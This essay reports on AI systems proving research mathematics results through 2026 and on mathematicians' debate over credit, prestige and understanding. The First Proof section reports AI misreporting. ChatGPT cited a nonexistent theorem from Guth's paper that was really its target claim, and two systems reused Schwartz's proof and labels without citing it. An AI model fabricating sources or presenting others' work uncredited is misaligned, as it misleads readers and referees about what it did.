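# How AI progress in research mathematics is changing mathematicians' views of their field and its prestige

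## How mathematicians earn standing among themselves

Research mathematicians, most of whom hold university posts, work on questions that nobody has answered. Hardly anyone outside the subject can follow the work, so they have to judge one another. A mathematician's standing is their reputation among other mathematicians, and for a long time it has depended mostly on proving results that other good mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Standing leads to jobs, prizes and, for a very few, some fame. Since 2025 AI systems have been proving such results too, and mathematicians have begun to argue in public about what they should honour. They were already disagreeing about this, more quietly, decades earlier.

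### The vocabulary, with prime numbers

A prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on. Euclid showed in the third century BCE that the list never ends. The English number theorist G. H. Hardy (1940), in *A Mathematician's Apology*, used the argument as his first specimen of first-rate mathematics, and it takes only a few lines. Suppose the list did end, at some last prime P. Multiply all the primes together, add 1, and call the result Q. Dividing Q by any prime on the list leaves remainder 1, so no prime on the list divides it. But some prime must divide Q, since some prime divides every whole number above 1. That prime is missing from a list that was supposed to be complete, so the list can't have ended at P. (Had it ended at 13, Q would be 30,031, which is 59 times 509, and neither of those is on the list.)

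A proof is an argument that establishes a mathematical statement, which is then called a theorem. A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians believe but haven't proved. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13 or 17 and 19. An open problem is any question that mathematicians have stated but not answered, whether or not they have a guess. One example is finding the smallest gap between primes that keeps occurring however far out you go.

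In April 2013 Yitang Zhang of the University of New Hampshire proved that there are infinitely many pairs of primes at most 70 million apart, as R&D World reported. Nobody had shown this for any fixed gap before, so Zhang has priority, the credit that goes to whoever proves a result first. James Maynard, then a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, soon cut the gap to 600 by a different and simpler method, and won a Fields Medal in 2022. Priority matters a great deal to mathematicians, but someone who later finds a better idea can earn as much standing.

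Other people check a proof before anyone relies on it. A journal sends it to referees, specialists who read it and advise the editors, but colleagues often check it first. Before Zhang's work, Andrew Granville found a flaw in a much-discussed proof about unusually close primes, according to Plus Magazine's *Elusive twins*. Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım later produced a sound argument.

A computer can also check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language. To put Euclid's theorem into Lean, someone writes a definition of "prime", then the statement that for every number n there is a prime at least as large as n, then the argument, in steps small enough for the program to test against the rules of logic. One standard argument multiplies all the whole numbers from 1 to n, adds 1, and takes the result's smallest factor greater than 1. That factor has to be prime. If it were n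 or smaller, it would divide the product, so it would also have to divide 1, which no number above 1 does. The finished text is a formalized proof, and this one is in Mathlib, a shared library of formalized mathematics that volunteers maintain.

Even when a proof passes a computer check, no machine certifies that the statement means what its author intended, as Benjamin Collas (2026) points out in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*. If somebody carelessly defined "prime" as "odd", Lean would accept a proof that there are infinitely many "primes", but the proof would really be about odd numbers.

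### From open problem to professorship

Mathematicians value a problem partly because others have failed to solve it. After Maynard's work, an online collaboration called Polymath lowered the proven bound on gaps between primes to 246, where it stayed for twelve years. Julia Stadlmann of Oxford reached 240 on August 31, 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026), and AI systems went lower within days. An improvement of six was worth announcing because mathematicians had gone so long without making any.

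But failed attempts at a problem aren't enough to make its solution prestigious. Hardy gives the example of 8712 and 9801, the only four-digit numbers that are whole multiples of their own reversals (4 × 2178 and 9 × 1089). He thought this fit for a puzzle column. He wanted theorems to be serious, meaning that they connect ideas that themselves connect to many others. Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for n above 2, meets that standard. People cared about the mathematics they had to build to settle it. On the panel that became Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University remarked that nobody really cares whether the bare statement is true.

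Kontorovich also warned against reading too much into a problem's age. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left thousands of questions, and some problems with a reputation for being hard can be solved with known techniques as soon as someone with the right background looks at them. A problem may stay open for fifty years because many good mathematicians failed to solve it, or because only a few people looked at it briefly.

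The American geometer William Thurston (1994) wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that when a mathematician of middling standing is the first to prove a theorem that others recognise as significant, that person's standing rises at once. They usually also become more productive. Thurston attributed the added productivity to greater self-esteem, to colleagues taking them more seriously and bringing them ideas, and above all to the breakthrough itself, since a new way of thinking tends to work on more than one problem.

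The race for priority can discourage mathematicians from working out results that others have announced. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, says his best theorem is one he never wrote down. He announced it as a remark on the last slide of a conference talk, hoping that a younger colleague would work out the details. Nobody did, and he thinks this was because he had already taken the credit by announcing it, leaving none for whoever finished the work. Credit also sometimes goes to the wrong person. Hardy's example is Farey, who is famous for a theorem that Haros had proved fourteen years earlier.

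Other mathematicians then have to accept the result, and this process is more social than outsiders tend to think. According to Thurston, mathematicians are quite good at sensing where an argument is weak, but rather bad at checking formal correctness line by line. When Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, experts came to believe it was basically right because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. This works less well when a proof has few such ideas to judge. In 1998 Tom Hales completed a proof that the way grocers stack oranges is the densest possible packing of spheres, with the help of a program of more than 100,000 lines. Referees for the *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the most respected journal in the field, worked on it for years until they "became exhausted and quit", according to an essay in Boston Review. The journal published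 the proof anyway. Hales then spent eleven years leading a team that turned it into a formalized proof.

Publishing a theorem leads to other rewards, such as letters of recommendation, a post, promotion, invitations to speak and prizes. Mathematicians say they give these out by judgement. Kontorovich claimed that some Fields medallists have an h-index, a citation score, of about four, which a doctoral student might have. He said problems start when a department has to persuade a dean who can't read the papers. Ravi Vakil of Stanford, president of the American Mathematical Society, described colleagues arguing over coffee about whether a result was impressive, and conceded that such a system is very open to abuse. Collas sounds less cheerful. He says that grants and publication counts reward theorems, and that nothing directly rewards understanding. Both views could be right, since Vakil and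 Kontorovich are talking about what mathematicians think of each other and Collas about what institutions will fund.

Bessis dislikes much of this but grants that it kept the subject unusually honest. A proof is right or wrong regardless of who your supervisor was, which leaves less room for nepotism than in most disciplines.

### The Fields Medal and the Millennium Prize Problems

Every four years, at its International Congress of Mathematicians, the International Mathematical Union gives the Fields Medal to between two and four people under 40, for work already done and for the promise of more. Each winner receives a modest 15,000 Canadian dollars. *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to 4 of World's Top Mathematicians* (Duong and Sumner, 2026) describes the latest winners' work. Hong Wang solved the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya problem, a century-old question about how little space a needle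 needs to point in every direction. John Pardon proved the 20-year-old MNOP conjecture that two ways of counting curves always agree. Yu Deng derived the Boltzmann equation, which describes gases, from the mathematics of colliding spheres, part of a programme that David Hilbert set out in 1900. Jacob Tsimerman proved a conjecture of Griffiths, and the union also honoured him for bringing tools from logic into geometry and number theory.

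The medal rewards new methods as well as famous solutions. No one received it for explaining mathematics. Hannah Fry received a separate award, the Leelavati Prize, for public outreach.

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of the hardest questions in mathematics as its Millennium Prize Problems and offered one million dollars for solving each. A solution can win only if it has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. The institute decides at its sole discretion whether a solution has gained that acceptance, and it does not explain its decisions (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022).

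Before AI-assisted work changed the count in 2026, only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, as part of a much broader conjecture of Thurston's, in papers that he posted online in 2002 and 2003. The papers were so terse that several teams of mathematicians wrote hundreds of pages to fill in the details before the profession was satisfied. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered the million-dollar prize to Perelman, not to the mathematicians who had filled in the details, and he turned it down in 2010.

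### Hardy and Thurston on what deserves honour

G. H. Hardy thought a mathematician's job was to prove new theorems. "Exposition, criticism, appreciation, is work for second-rate minds," he wrote on the first page of *A Mathematician's Apology*. He included himself in that judgment. He was past sixty, and said he was writing about mathematics because he no longer had the energy to do any. He was also frank about ambition, and thought mathematical fame "one of the soundest and steadiest of investments" because no other subject had such clear and widely accepted standards.

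Hardy judged a theorem by its beauty and its seriousness, both of which depend on a reader who sees the point. He didn't count theorems or value difficulty for its own sake, and he ranked Euclid's proof in the highest class even though it takes a beginner less than an hour. But he refused to honour the separate work of getting other people to see the point of a theorem.

Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, wrote the essay usually cited for the opposite view. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that the essay, which people tend to quote as timeless wisdom, was a reply in his own defense. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had warned against speculative mathematics and offered Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces as an example, "a grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints". Thurston answered that they were measuring the wrong thing, and that the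 test of success is whether mathematicians' work "enables *people* to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". He noted that people new to computers will print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they had no use for the list, and he thought a profession that counts theorems makes the same mistake.

From this he concluded that the community's emphasis on what he called theorem-credits slows mathematics down, because whoever proves a theorem depends on ideas that many others worked out and shared. He compared this to soccer, where one or two players score but nobody concludes that the rest of the team's effort was wasted. He had seen the harm firsthand, having once proved so much so quickly that other people left the subfield.

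Jaffe and Quinn (1994), in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, were polite but unconvinced. They thought Thurston was describing the kind of understanding a teacher hopes to give students, and that such an exceptionally able mathematician should be careful about generalising from what was enough for him. Thurston's own account partly supports them. He mailed his notes on three-dimensional spaces to about 1,200 people, and the notes spread understanding but left others to spend a lot of time on missing details. Readers told him that the notes were inspiring and that a seminar had just spent three weeks working out the details of one section.

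The two views could coexist for decades because in practice they rarely led to different judgments. Proving a hard conjecture generally required a new way of thinking, which others could learn from the proof. Mathematicians who honoured the theorem, as Hardy did, therefore usually rewarded the understanding that Thurston cared about as well. Bessis offers his own career as an example. He made his name by settling an old conjecture in his area, but he considers the definitions that made the proof possible to be far better work. Although he got no direct credit for the definitions, this hardly mattered because he got credit for the proof. That is one person's testimony, though Peter Scholze, a 2018 Fields medallist, has described the link in the other direction, saying that good definitions can't come from pure thought and that finding them takes the right problem.

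The arrangement failed some people, mainly those who only explained. It also had trouble with proofs that settled a question without helping anyone understand it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used 1,200 hours of computer time to prove that four colours are enough for any map. According to the Boston Review essay, nobody seriously doubted the result. The British mathematician Frank Bonsall objected that he could not reach his own understanding of an argument that was partly "hidden away in a box". *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) argues that a proof nobody can follow establishes a fact, but that the fact is not yet part of the community's knowledge. Such cases were rare enough that mathematicians could treat them as exceptions.

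It also helped that mathematicians mostly voiced Thurston's view in private. Bessis says they complain among themselves about the obsession with priority but keep to the code in public. Venkatesh (2025), in *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines*, similarly observes that throughout the modern period mathematicians have discussed the human side of their subject largely out of print, and that this discussion surfaces at moments of tension. Thurston, answering a worried student online two years before his death, said he found it easier to write what seemed real because he had "no cause to fear how I will be judged".

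### Mathematics as a competition

Akshay Venkatesh, of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, raised the matter again at the congress in Philadelphia in July 2026. The Quanta panel had started by discussing the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. Venkatesh said that the Olympiad had helped to make mathematics look like a competition, "even among mathematicians", and that this was particularly unhelpful now. Vakil, once a formidable contestant himself, defended the Olympiad for getting millions of children to practise thinking. But he agreed that seeing mathematics as a competition was dangerous, because people who do badly in contests conclude that they are no good and leave.

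Venkatesh went further and questioned whether proof is the central activity of mathematics. He thinks of his own mathematical work as telling a story that will interest his colleagues, with proofs as part of the grammar. Vakil agreed, and said mathematicians had always valued understanding and had used various proxies for it.

The competition is real, however. Thurston, who wanted less of it, called the system of grades, letters, hiring and prizes "fiercely competitive", and Hardy thought the desire for reputation a decent motive for doing mathematics. As an alternative, Venkatesh recalls arriving at graduate school, meeting people much better than he was, and deciding that he would be happy to spend his life on the subject anyway. He won a Fields Medal in 2018, so his experience may not reflect that of mathematicians who never win one.

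## What AI systems have proved since 2025

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the school contest over which Venkatesh and Vakil disagreed a year later. Few mathematicians had expected this so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, but they had a good reason not to worry, because the people who set olympiad problems already know the answers. Over the next seventeen months AI systems moved on to questions that nobody had been able to answer.

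### The first research results

Early on, people did much of the work. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve writes short programs and keeps altering the ones that score best. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three colleagues tried it on 67 problems in the first half of 2025. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known answer to 23 of them, matched it on 36, and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, one of the four, estimated that an expert in the right area could have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

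In October 2025 Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to answer a question that had been open for 42 years. Yurii Nesterov had devised a popular method for finding the lowest point of a function, but nobody had proved that it always converges instead of overshooting forever. ChatGPT kept giving Ryu wrong proofs that contained useful steps, so he checked each attempt and fed the correct parts back in. A simplified case took him about twelve hours over three days, and the full proof took a few more days. He thought a top optimization journal would have published the proof, though he didn't consider it especially creative.

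The same month, an OpenAI executive wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from Erdős's list. It had found solutions that were already in the literature, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Real solutions followed, and by January 2026 several problems in the archive of Erdős problems had changed from "open" to "solved" with AI credited, Storyboard18 reported. Most of these solutions reused known techniques.

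Specialists took more notice of problem 1196, which an amateur solved with ChatGPT in April 2026. It concerns primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers where none divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. Earlier attempts began by translating the problem into the language of probability. GPT left it in its original language and found an argument that implicitly connected the two. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford compared the argument to a chess opening that human taste had kept everyone from considering. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "reasonably interesting" and rated it above the earlier Erdős solutions.

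### First Proof

Companies were choosing which successes to announce, so eleven mathematicians set up their own test, First Proof. In February 2026 they posted ten lemmas, small theorems used to prove bigger ones, from their own unreleased papers and gave anyone a week to try to prove them with AI. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple had been open for years before the mathematicians proved them.

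*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reported that OpenAI's internal model seemed to solve five problems and DeepMind's Aletheia six, though experts were divided over one of the six. Each solved several that the other missed. The best public models had solved two in the organisers' own trials, and outsiders who had several models check one another's work added only one more. The Harvard Mathematics Department put the overall total at six or more, while Litt put it at perhaps eight and added that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". No one could be sure how much help the models had received.

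*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round of tests, which the organisers ran entirely themselves. Mathematicians supplied problems that they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. The organisers first tried the problems on strong public models for up to thirty minutes, and none solved any of the ten. They then tested four systems with no human help: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three "harnesses" (programs that call public models repeatedly) from academic teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, UCLA, and Princeton. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 answers, which carried code names.

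The referees passed at least one answer to seven of the ten problems, either as essentially flawless or as needing only minor revisions. The best result was on an equation that describes heat under random noise. A team of three mathematicians had taken four to five weeks to prove that the system can have at most one long-run equilibrium. The Zurich harness proved it by a different route for $313, with a somewhat stronger intermediate result, and all three referees called that proof essentially flawless.

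ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost between $8 and $16 a problem, and the harnesses mostly cost between about $40 and $760. The most expensive attempt, at $951, was on a geometry problem by Larry Guth on which no system made substantial progress. ChatGPT's attempt at the same problem relied on a theorem that it attributed to one of Guth's own papers. The theorem isn't in that paper, and it amounts to the statement ChatGPT was supposed to prove.

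Richard Schwartz's problem shows that a passing grade can be hard to interpret. He had spent about four years, off and on, settling an old question about paper Möbius bands, and he submitted a variant that no one could answer just by quoting his paper. He expected a good graduate student who knew the original proof to solve it fairly quickly. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. Two of them never cited it, although they even reused his labels for the lines in his diagrams. The organisers said they would have flagged a human author for plagiarism.

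Howlett's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that the best single system scored six or seven out of ten. Nature correctly concluded that the public models tested fell short of top mathematicians, but an unreleased model had solved a much harder problem three weeks earlier.

### The unit distance conjecture

Among n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2n. In 1946 Erdős found arrangements with more pairs by shrinking the grid so that a diagonal distance becomes the unit. For example, 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so a point well inside a large grid has sixteen others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts those sixteen points at distance one. Using 1,105 in place of 65 gives thirty-two neighbours.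 The number of neighbours keeps growing as the grid does, but more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.001. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could make the average number of neighbours grow as fast as a fixed power of n. The best proven upper bound on the number of pairs, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain the disproof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with larger and larger number systems of a similar kind. Each number in these systems has several complex coordinates, and some numbers have size 1 in every coordinate. Those numbers serve as the steps from a point to its neighbours. The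 construction takes all the points within a bounded window and keeps only one coordinate of each, which gives points in an ordinary plane with the unit distances intact.

The construction works because the number of points and the number of neighbours both grow exponentially in f. Suppose, with invented figures, that the window holds n = 10^f points and each point has 2^f neighbours. Each point then has about n^0.3 neighbours, whatever the value of f. Erdős thought the number of neighbours could not grow as a fixed power of n.

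In most sequences of number systems this fails, because the points thin out too quickly as f grows. But Golod and Shafarevich had shown long ago how to build infinite sequences in which the thinning stays limited. One can also make a fixed prime, such as 101, split into as many factors as possible in every system of the sequence, and combinations of those factors supply the steps. The true gain is much smaller than in the invented figures above. The mathematicians' simplified proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin soon raised it to 1.014, which is still far below 4/3, as Senger (2026) points out in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*.

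The model produced the original proof in one run, with no mathematical contribution from people. OpenAI's staff then improved the writing with help from Codex, the company's coding tool. Nine mathematicians later checked, shortened and generalised the proof. For example, the model had used many fixed primes, and Sawin saw that one was enough. *Beyond the Library*, a 2026 paper on automatic formalization, reports a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes only two older theorems.

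 The company behind Aleph Prover needed roughly 33,000 lines for the same result, according to *Beyond the Library*.

Noga Alon, who had heard Erdős lecture on the problem many times, called the solution an outstanding achievement and said that probably everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the solution to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof had come close to that. But he was also relieved that the model had found a counterexample, because he could more easily imagine a machine doing that by luck than proving the conjecture. He had at first misheard the news as a proof and spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians.

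Thomas Bloom, who runs the website of Erdős problems, had a similar reaction. He asked whether the result taught anyone something new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes", because it showed that number theory has more to offer geometry than people had suspected. Later work supports him. By August, Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues had written a paper showing that the well-known sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers. OpenAI lists the paper among the research that the disproof inspired.

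### Summer 2026

By July 2026 someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. According to the conjecture, if a rule moves every point of a space by polynomial formulas and changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial rule must undo it. This is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in a post that month, "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample", that the example is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

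At the start of August, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its next model, Astra. In one of them, the model constructed the first known non-sofic group. A group is, roughly, a system of symmetries, and it is sofic if shufflings of finite sets can imitate it as closely as you like. Nobody had known whether every group was sofic. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model generated the arguments, people then wrote them up with its help, and the model formalized each one in Lean.

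One of the ten results extends Henry Yuen's 2016 theorem about quantum games. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen wrote that he had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier and it hadn't got far. He was gratified that the new proof started where his own paper left off, and he thought it got past the limits of his method with tricks that operator theorists probably already knew collectively. Marcus reported in *Two critical updates re* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then reproduced half of the ten results within 24 hours using the public version of Fable. Alpöge did have the advantage of knowing that the problems could be solved.

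Also in August, Anthropic announced a theorem about the zeta function, which governs how the primes are spread out. Staff had asked an unreleased version of Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it produced this result along the way, expressing doubt about it until staff encouraged it to continue. James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. The magazine reported that the Riemann hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

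On September 8 OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. Two mathematicians who had been working on it, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, alleged that the company had used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies this.

### The release of October 6

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in almost every area of mathematics. The company had given its unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI said that almost all of the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

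Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed the release in its first four days in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, so Gowers's consolation from May no longer applied. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues guess cost between $100 and $1,000.

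By October 8, OpenAI had removed three manuscripts over a sign error. It had formalized the main results of 300 of the remaining 719 (42%), according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). By October 10 it had also repaired fourteen other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formalized statements matched the original problems, the gap Collas warned about.

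The model proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists for whole numbers, but had failed to extend the result to fractions. The 62-page proof relies on two other new theorems from the same release, so a referee would have to check three manuscripts before accepting it.

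Many of the papers are also very hard to read. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician found that OpenAI's model had solved one of his favourite problems, and said that as a journal editor he would have put the paper "straight into the bin".

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The result from October 6 that impressed number theorists most was about the zeta function. This function takes a complex number and returns another, and the inputs for which it returns zero determine how regularly the primes occur. The zeros that matter all have a real part between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the real part is always 1/2. Their real parts are symmetric about 1/2, so a zero with real part 0.9 would come with another at 0.1.

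A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a number x. If no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above θ, the estimate is off by at most about x^θ. For example, there are roughly 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰, and if the Riemann hypothesis holds, the error is at most around 10⁴⁰. Before October, nobody could prove a bound of this form for any θ below 1. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a thin region at the edge of the critical strip, and that region narrows towards nothing as you go up.

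OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8. In the example, that limits the error to around 10⁷⁰. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip is now known to be empty. The proof also covers the related functions that govern primes in regular sequences, such as the primes ending in 7. It therefore rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that number theorists had been working around for decades.

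The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the easiest of the major results to trust. The statement that Lean checked is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so it is unlikely to differ from the intended claim, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had also unpacked the argument by October 19, unlike other recent AI proofs, and quotes one mathematician who calls the implications "staggering".

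If a human had proved this result, "it would be an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", the number theorist Alex Kontorovich said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). Frank Calegari, also a number theorist, wrote that no one had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. People disagreed about its originality. The manuscript contains a new sieve, a tool for counting primes by striking out multiples, but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. One online commentator saw "nothing much" new in it. OpenAI said that this result didn't come from its standard procedure, so the three-hour average doesn't show what resources it took.

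### October to December

The same release included a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns a long list of equations, each fixing the difference between two unknowns, with a promise that some choice of values satisfies 99% of them. Khot conjectured that finding values that satisfy even 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a huge class of problems with no known fast method. Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Aaronson (2026), who is married to her, describes how she spent weeks deciphering the proof with Khot, other specialists and GPT-6 Astra. She identified the innovation as a new code, a way of writing information redundantly. In November she lectured on the proof for three hours without reaching the last part of the argument.

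On October 26 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most computer scientists had assumed was true. The hypothesis says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially in n, where 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). This is only slightly slower than exponential growth and doesn't help in practice, but many theorems had assumed the hypothesis. Anthropic's October 2026 paper "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of such an algorithm ten days earlier with no human input.

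In early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. By the time the company announced this proof, specialists had read and understood it, and four of them had written an exposition. Aaronson was pleased to be right but disappointed that people hadn't proved it first. He thought they very likely would have, given some more years.

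On November 20 an AI system's computer-checked proof settled the Riemann hypothesis. Four days later OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in her November 2026 post "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!", calls the two big open problems in optimization. One solution is an algorithm for linear programming whose number of steps doesn't depend on how many digits the data have. Linear programming means finding the best outcome under a set of linear limits. The other solution disproves the conjecture that a short path of edges always joins any two corners of a many-dimensional polyhedron.

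People had a larger part in the most recent result. On December 2 Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about how often unique factorization fails in various ways in number systems. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of AI agents to the proof, and a computer checked the main theorems, according to Radar Digital's December 2026 report "DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...".

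### What the success rates leave out

First Proof's result of seven out of ten in June and OpenAI's 372 out of about 4,000 in October come from very different tests, so the lower rate does not by itself show a decline. First Proof used problems that someone had already solved in eight pages or less, and its organisers counted a problem as solved if any one of four systems succeeded. OpenAI's problems were open, and specialists had failed to solve some of them for decades. Counting only full solutions lowers OpenAI's rate from about 9% to about 6%. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had mentioned a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement, so the figure depends heavily on which problems are included.

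OpenAI has said little about how it chose the problems in its October release or where the model failed. It published prompts and condensed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. Aaronson was surprised not to find his own conjecture among them. "Surely they tried it," he wrote, and wondered whether it was so much harder than the rest. In August the company had published ten successes, each on a problem that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) remarked that it had not reported how many other problems it had spent the same money on without success. Before these releases, Tao had complained of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

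The failures matter for judging what the model can do, but the successes are inexpensive even when the failures are counted. Leech and colleagues guess that each successful attempt cost between $100 and $1,000. If all 4,000 attempts cost that much, OpenAI paid between about $1,700 and $17,000 for each full solution. A postdoctoral researcher costs a university more than that for a few months' work, and may not solve an open problem in that time.

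A different limitation of First Proof is that it does not test whether AI can find good conjectures, definitions and frameworks. Its organisers acknowledge this and consider such work at least as important as proving things, but they have no concrete proposal for testing it.

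## Why solving a famous problem no longer shows that the solver had new ideas

Bessis published *The fall of the theorem economy* in April 2026, when the best public evidence of AI's mathematical ability was still First Proof's ten lemmas and some Erdős problems. He argued that mathematicians had been treating solved problems as a sign of something they couldn't measure directly, and that AI would soon make that sign useless.

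### The certificate

Bessis thinks the lasting value of mathematics lies in concepts and the understanding they give people. He illustrates this with one of his own theorems in Garside theory, a branch of algebra that grew out of the study of braids. Once he had the right definitions, the proof took a few routine pages. The hard part was sensing that something like the theorem ought to be true and finding a language in which it was easy to state. He never submitted the paper to a journal, but dozens of papers cite it, and a 700-page book on the subject uses its language.

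Nobody can score this kind of work objectively. A hiring committee can easily find out whether a candidate has proved a well-known conjecture, but the value of a definition depends on what people do with it, perhaps decades later, and specialists may disagree in the meantime. Bessis thinks this is why mathematicians adopted a code of honour in which, as he puts it with some exaggeration, "definitions are worth zero points" and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems.

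Solving a famous problem used to show that the solver had new ideas, because people find proving things so difficult. Nobody can search through millions of combinations of known steps, or hold a very long argument in mind without some idea that organises it, so people had to invent concepts that made the proofs of hard theorems short enough to think through. If a conjecture had stood for fifty years and good mathematicians had tried all the standard methods on it, they could infer that whoever proved it had an idea they lacked. Even people in distant fields could infer this without being able to follow the idea. Bessis calls a solved conjecture "a cryptographic proof that you had come up with a genuine conceptual innovation". In cryptography, you can convince a stranger that you know a secret without revealing it, by doing something that only a person who knew the secret could do.

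AI can prove a theorem without new ideas, because a model can try far more approaches than a person can and carry a very long argument through to the end. Its proof may therefore contain no concept that anyone else can use. In April, Bessis supported this point with Daniel Litt's reading of the First Proof answers. Litt noticed that human authors often develop new objects and terms to capture what they are doing, "while the models usually just plow ahead". Even in correct AI answers, he often couldn't identify the main idea or the obstacle it was supposed to overcome. If theorems can be proved without new concepts, then proving one no longer shows that the solver had any, and a profession that keeps rewarding theorems may not get the concepts it meant to encourage.

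In April, the worst case Bessis imagined was an unreadable machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year. By November he expected a proof soon, perhaps as early as 2027. Bessis (2026) recounts in *Beyond the theorem economy* that one came two days after he lectured on the subject in Paris.

### Connections that nobody had noticed

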